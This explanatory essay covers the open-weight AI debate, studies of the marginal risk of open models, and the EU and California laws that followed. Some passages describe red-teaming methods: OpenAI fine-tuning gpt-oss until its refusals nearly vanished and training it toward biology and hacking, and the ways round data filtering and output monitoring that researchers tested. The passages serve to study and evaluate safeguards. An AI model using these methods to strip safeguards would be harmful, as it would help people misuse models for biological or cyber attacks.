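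Sexual images made without consent are a much better example for Harris. The people who make them are mostly individuals or online groups, and they target acquaintances and public figures. Before open image models, people made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used an older technique to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Existing defences rely mostly on platforms taking pictures down. But open image models made it possible to fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and then share the fine-tuned model with people who had no technical skill. The maker of a hosted image generator can enforce limits that users of an open one easily remove. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to several real incidents and concluded that the marginal risk was considerable. Of the seven published misuse studies they assessed, only the Stanford Internet Observatory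 and Thorn's 2023 study of child sexual abuse images covered all six steps. Harris also relies on that study.

Harris's case is stronger for image abuse than for elections, although elections are his speciality. A propagandist can get text almost anywhere, including from a hosted model whose maker cannot easily tell propaganda from ordinary political writing, but then has to find an audience. For someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate, the obstacle is getting the picture, and a hosted service can recognise that request and refuse it. Harris's remedy came late for image models, which already ran on iPhones and MacBooks by 2024. Kapoor and colleagues therefore thought it generally infeasible to stop their spread, and preferred action against versions built for abuse and against the people who distribute the images.

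The underlying disagreement is about who has to prove what. Kapoor and colleagues wanted policymakers to consider further intervention only once research had shown a significant marginal risk. Harris wanted developers to show that a model was safe before they released it. Where evidence is missing, as it was for most of the seven studies, developers could release a model under Kapoor and colleagues' rule but not under Harris's. The framework cannot settle this disagreement. Its designers acknowledged that it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

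In July 2024 the US government took a position closer to that of Kapoor and colleagues. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. But it agreed with Harris that several safeguards used on hosted models do not reliably work once the weights are public. It thought developers might do better by weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release, though it said little was known about how well this worked. Researchers published two substantial experiments on these questions in August 2025.

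### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in over five years, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Earlier developers had typically tested whether the version they released refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that an attacker would modify that version. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Such an attacker is close to Harris's "sophisticated threat actor".

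They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on hacking.

The biology results were mixed. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. The altered model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

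The researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, but its hacking barely improved. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, which require a model to chain many steps together, every model tested scored 0% unless it received hints. These results date from mid-2025 and don't show what newer open-weight models, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, can do.

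OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk and released it. The company says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even the altered versions stayed below the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. If anything, the comparison with other open-weight models overstated the added risk, because the researchers did not give those models the same malicious training. But OpenAI was judging its own product, mostly with harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and its researchers admitted that better data or tools might have made the model more capable.

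The experiment confirms Harris's claim that people can remove a model's refusals, and partly confirms that fine-tuning can make it better at dangerous work. It weakens the claim that altering an open model gives attackers abilities far beyond what they could already get. Whether gpt-oss was fit for release depends on the test used. It passes OpenAI's test, which is based on what an attacker could do once the safeguards are gone, but clearly fails Harris's, which compares the cost of removing the safeguards with that of training a similar model, since some extra training was enough to remove them.

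Wallace and colleagues noticed a danger in their own approach. If each developer compares a new model only with the open models already available, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any one release looking like a big change. They recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well. This is a concession to Harris, whose proposed thresholds do not change when a rival has already released a more dangerous model.

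### Removing knowledge before training

A model's refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested what happens if a model never learns that knowledge. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Software first searched each document for suspicious terms. One version of the filter dropped every document that contained two or more, about 8% of the main training set. In another, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

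The filtered models did as well as the others on general knowledge but no better than chance on one version of the biology test. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning them for 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of material that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood this far better than models with earlier safeguards, which people can typically undo within a few hundred steps.

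Harris recommended keeping weapons-related material out of training data, but he expected fine-tuning to undo some of the benefit. On this evidence, he was too pessimistic about his proposal. But filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half and found no substantial effect on the model's knowledge.

An attacker could also go further than the researchers, whose attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They acknowledged that anyone able to run it could cheaply run a longer one, but thought good data would be harder to find, since the harmless substitute they used had cost its makers more than $200,000 to assemble. A simpler way around the filter is to give the model a document containing the missing facts, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's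 internal processing of harmful topics, made this harder, but no safeguard they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

Filtering also protects against only some of the dangers Harris lists. It works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as how a virus behaves. O'Brien and colleagues found that it does not seem to work on tendencies such as producing toxic text, which don't depend on rare facts. So it might make an open-weight model less useful to a bioterrorist, but it would have done little to prevent GPT-4chan.

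### How far open-weight models trail

Separate software also protects hosted models by reading each answer and blocking dangerous ones. Neither experiment could give an open model this protection, because, as *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out, people who run a model themselves can leave the software out. How long this protection matters depends on how soon an open-weight model can do what the hosted ones can.

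O'Brien and colleagues, citing research from 2024, estimate that open models trail the best hosted ones by six to twelve months. Both sides of the argument can use this lag. Companies and governments get some warning because they can see what a hosted model does before an equally capable open one exists, and defenders can use the stronger model first. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best hosted models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. It also warns that keeping the best models closed because of speculative risks could produce "digital feudalism".

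But with a lag of months, a reassuring test result soon goes out of date. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as "High" for biological risk. If the lag held, open-weight models would have reached the same level of ability between January and July 2026. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach it if progress continued, and said developers would probably need new safeguards to keep releasing them safely.

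## What became of his proposals in European and Californian law

In the months before December 2023, Harris met officials in Washington and Brussels who were drafting rules for AI. They most wanted to discuss how to handle open-source models, which companies were lobbying the European Union to exempt. Harris responded with 21 recommendations. No government has adopted his proposed pause on open-weight releases or his licensing scheme. Several of his other ideas have become law in some form, but many people were proposing similar things, so it is hard to say how much he influenced any of these laws.

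### The programme

Under the programme, developers would register every model above certain thresholds, including those already released. A regulator could block a model that had not passed its tests, and a company that kept breaking the rules would lose its licence to deploy any model. Before release, the company's own staff and then independent testers would look for dangerous abilities, and outside auditors would check the company's risk assessment. Developers would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and would have to tell the government when they discovered that a safeguard had failed. Sellers of AI chips and cloud computing would check who their customers were, as banks do.

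Companies that distribute AI-generated content would have other duties. Social networks, search engines and messaging services would display Content Credentials, a standard for signed records of where a picture or recording came from. Phone makers would build the same standard into their cameras. Encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal would have to investigate accounts that users reported for abusive content.

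Harris first looked for rules that only open-weight models needed. He found very few, because a hosted model can also produce an unlabelled fake or explain how to make a poison, and its maker can also skip the tests. He concluded that, apart from the pause, open-weight models needed no special law, but that they should not be exempt from the general one.

Rules that applied equally to open and closed AI systems would still affect them very unequally, and his rule on provenance data is the clearest case. He wanted every AI system without robust watermarks or similar records shut down within months, and open-weight models without them removed from sites such as Hugging Face. He also wrote that people could disable the watermark in some open image generators by deleting one line of code, and that he knew of no open-weight developer whose watermark users could not easily disable. If enforced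 as written, the rule might have removed every open image generator from the main download sites.

### Llama 2 and the thresholds

The effect of these rules depends on which models they cover. Harris would have classed a model as higher-risk if it exceeded any one of his limits on training compute, size or cost. He also suggested including models that beat current ones on standard evaluations or make highly realistic media. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, he set the compute limit a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

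The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. The total is therefore about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

| Test | Limit | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, training compute | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | About 120 times below |
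| Harris, size | 10 billion parameters | Seven times above |
| Harris, training cost | $100,000 | Far above |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | About 12 times below |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | Below both |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | About 120 times below |

Harris's cost test is by far the strictest. If the whole Llama 2 family cost around $6 million to train, as Kapoor and colleagues estimated, then the largest model cost about $3 million and the smallest more than $300,000, based on Meta's figures for chip hours. Even the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, would have counted as higher-risk. As computing gets cheaper, later developers could also train equally capable models for less and escape a limit set in dollars. Harris expected a standards body to keep adjusting the numbers.

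Legislators instead relied on training compute, which a developer can calculate before training starts, and set the threshold high enough to exempt nearly all developers. A model like Llama 2, Harris's main example of the danger, would have been exempt from the strictest duties in all three laws.

### The EU's partial exemption

According to Hendrix, Harris told the Senate in 2024 that companies had "pushed very, very hard" for full exemptions from the AI Act. The final Act gave them partial ones. Under Article 53, the four main duties of makers of general-purpose models are to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not the other two. Those based outside the EU also need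 not appoint a representative there.

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or require separate permission above a certain number of users. Llama 2's licence requires such permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so under these guidelines Llama 2 would not qualify. Meta's newer Muse Spark Open probably would not either, because its licence restricts commercial use.

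The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are public. These duties are close to what Harris asked for, and the compute limit is a tenth of the one he proposed. Below that limit, Europe gave open models the kind of exemption he had warned against, though the two duties it lifted are mostly paperwork. From his point of view, a more serious objection is that the exemption depends on the licence, and a permissive licence does not make a model safer.

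Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the people who made "Llama 2 Uncensored" would have had no duties under these provisions.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their makers a year later. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also requires AI systems, including open-source ones, to mark the content they generate. In August 2026 Anthropic explained how it was watermarking Claude's text to comply. In a Techdirt column, Mike Masnick objected that the law was aimed at a threat "that never really materialized" and would burden people who use AI properly.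 Harris would presumably welcome the marking, but it works best on hosted models, which worried him least.

### SB 1047 and altered copies

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closer to Harris's programme. The bill would have required developers of covered models to write a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, take reasonable care to prevent it from doing so, hire an independent auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Large computing centres would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, similar to the public infrastructure Harris favoured.

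The bill was also much narrower than his proposals. It covered only critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, so it did nothing about election deepfakes or sexual images. It also left out licensing. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies would not need a government agency's permission to train a model.

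The dispute over open weights was about who is responsible for a modified copy of a model. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models for fear of being held responsible for everything other people did with them. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year.

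The final text partly met Meta's objection. It required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, since open-weight developers cannot shut down copies that others run. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on fine-tuning a covered model would become responsible for the result. Below that level, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that altered copies did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Removing a model's refusals is cheap enough to fall below that level, so the company that released the weights would have remained responsible for the copies Harris feared most. Meta was therefore right that the bill would make releasing a very dangerous model legally risky, which for Harris would have been the purpose of such a law.

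There is little public evidence that Harris supported SB 1047, although the bill contained many of his ideas. When he testified to the U.S. Senate on September 17, 2024, SB 1047 and two election bills were awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. Harris spoke in favor of the election bills but did not mention SB 1047. Asked what Congress could add to California's laws, he said that licensing, registration and liability would be very costly for a state to enforce. California had a budget deficit and much smaller agencies than the federal government, and as home to the technology industry it would face higher costs than most states and perhaps more political resistance.

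Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Harris's alternative tests were designed to catch such models. But a bill that used those tests would have covered far more companies, and the industry was already fighting this one. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the office of Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough.

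### SB 53

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

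SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. It counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so publishing the weights triggers the same reports as opening a hosted service. Harris got what he wanted on this point, but the law lets the company decide whether to release a model. A developer that follows its own published framework may release weights that Harris would consider too dangerous.

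An earlier version of the California bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the provision before the final vote. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, this meant that catching a company breaking its promises would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers. Losing the audits matters a great deal if Harris is right about the incentives inside technology companies.

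CITED supported the law anyway. It signed Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), which compared the bill with the basic protections that lawmakers had failed to enact when social media was new.

### The election laws in court

Harris worked more directly on legislation about election deepfakes. With colleagues at the Brennan Center, he wrote a guide to help election officials prepare for AI threats. He told the senators to expect fakes of candidates, of election officials, and of people tampering with election equipment. The two California bills he helped draft covered all three.

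AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). AB 2839 applied to people who posted or reposted deepfakes. It covered altered audio or video that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record and that was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in the election result. Anyone who received such content could sue. The law allowed satire only if it was labeled as digitally altered.

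Newsom signed both bills on the day Harris testified. Christopher Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. That July, Kohls had posted a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", and Newsom had publicly denounced it. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, Elon Musk's X and the video platform Rumble later joined the challenge.

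Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. AB 2655 failed because of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) permanently bars the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble, but leaves open whether it also violates free speech.

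The US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). Judge Mendez accepted much of Harris's account of the problem. He found that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them, and he cited the fake calls in President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home in 2024. But the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate and ignored those that helped one. It also let almost anyone sue over a deepfake, even if it had not harmed them.

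Under the First Amendment, the state therefore had to prove that no less restrictive measure would work, and Mendez found that it had failed to do so. He suggested limiting the law to false statements about when, where or how to vote, or to fakes that actually intimidate voters, and letting only the injured candidates sue. He also pointed to fact-checking, including Community Notes on X. California's expert had testified that fakes spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. If so, the alternatives may be weaker than Mendez thought, but the state had to prove that.

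California appealed in September 2025 and asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655, the platform law. X replied in March that the state was forcing platforms to adopt "a government-imposed system for regulating certain political content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Kohls, Rumble and The Babylon Bee added that the law violates free speech, which would give the judges a ground for rejecting it even if they disagreed with Mendez about Section 230. Other states have run into the same problem. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a federal judge in Montana ruled in September 2026 for a political committee accused of breaking that state's new deepfake law.

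These rulings damage one part of Harris's programme much more than the rest. The courts have objected to laws that require platforms or users to take down certain political fakes, but disclosure rules for AI companies have fared better so far. California requires the companies to reveal what is in their training data, as Harris had proposed, and a district court refused a request from Musk's company xAI to suspend that law. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state was defending that decision on appeal.

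### CITED's agenda since 2025

After the defeats in August 2025, CITED had more success with labels than with removal. That October, Newsom signed the California AI Transparency Act of 2025, which the group had sponsored. It requires large platforms, messaging apps and search engines to identify AI-generated content, and makers of phones and cameras to let users embed provenance data in their pictures. In *California Is Getting its 'AI Act' Together*, Harris and CITED's director, Drew Liebert, celebrated this law and called SB 53 "an initial but important effort", but acknowledged that none of the new laws came close to the breadth of the EU's AI Act (Liebert and Harris, 2025).

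They would have preferred a strong national law, but called efforts in Washington to override state protections "misguided". They wanted California to do three things in 2026, none of which concerned open-weight models: ban the sale of people's precise location data, make companies assess and disclose how automated systems affect decisions about housing, jobs and credit, and hold platforms financially accountable for harm to children.

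The law they had sponsored does contain a rule on open weights. From January 1, 2027, a site that offers the weights or code of generative AI systems for download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to put the required provenance disclosures in its output. Harris had asked for something similar in 2023, when he wanted download sites to share responsibility for the models they host. The rule gives Hugging Face and Civitai a legal reason to check what people upload, which neither had when he asked them about Stable Diffusion 1.5. It cannot stop someone from downloading a compliant model and then disabling the disclosures.
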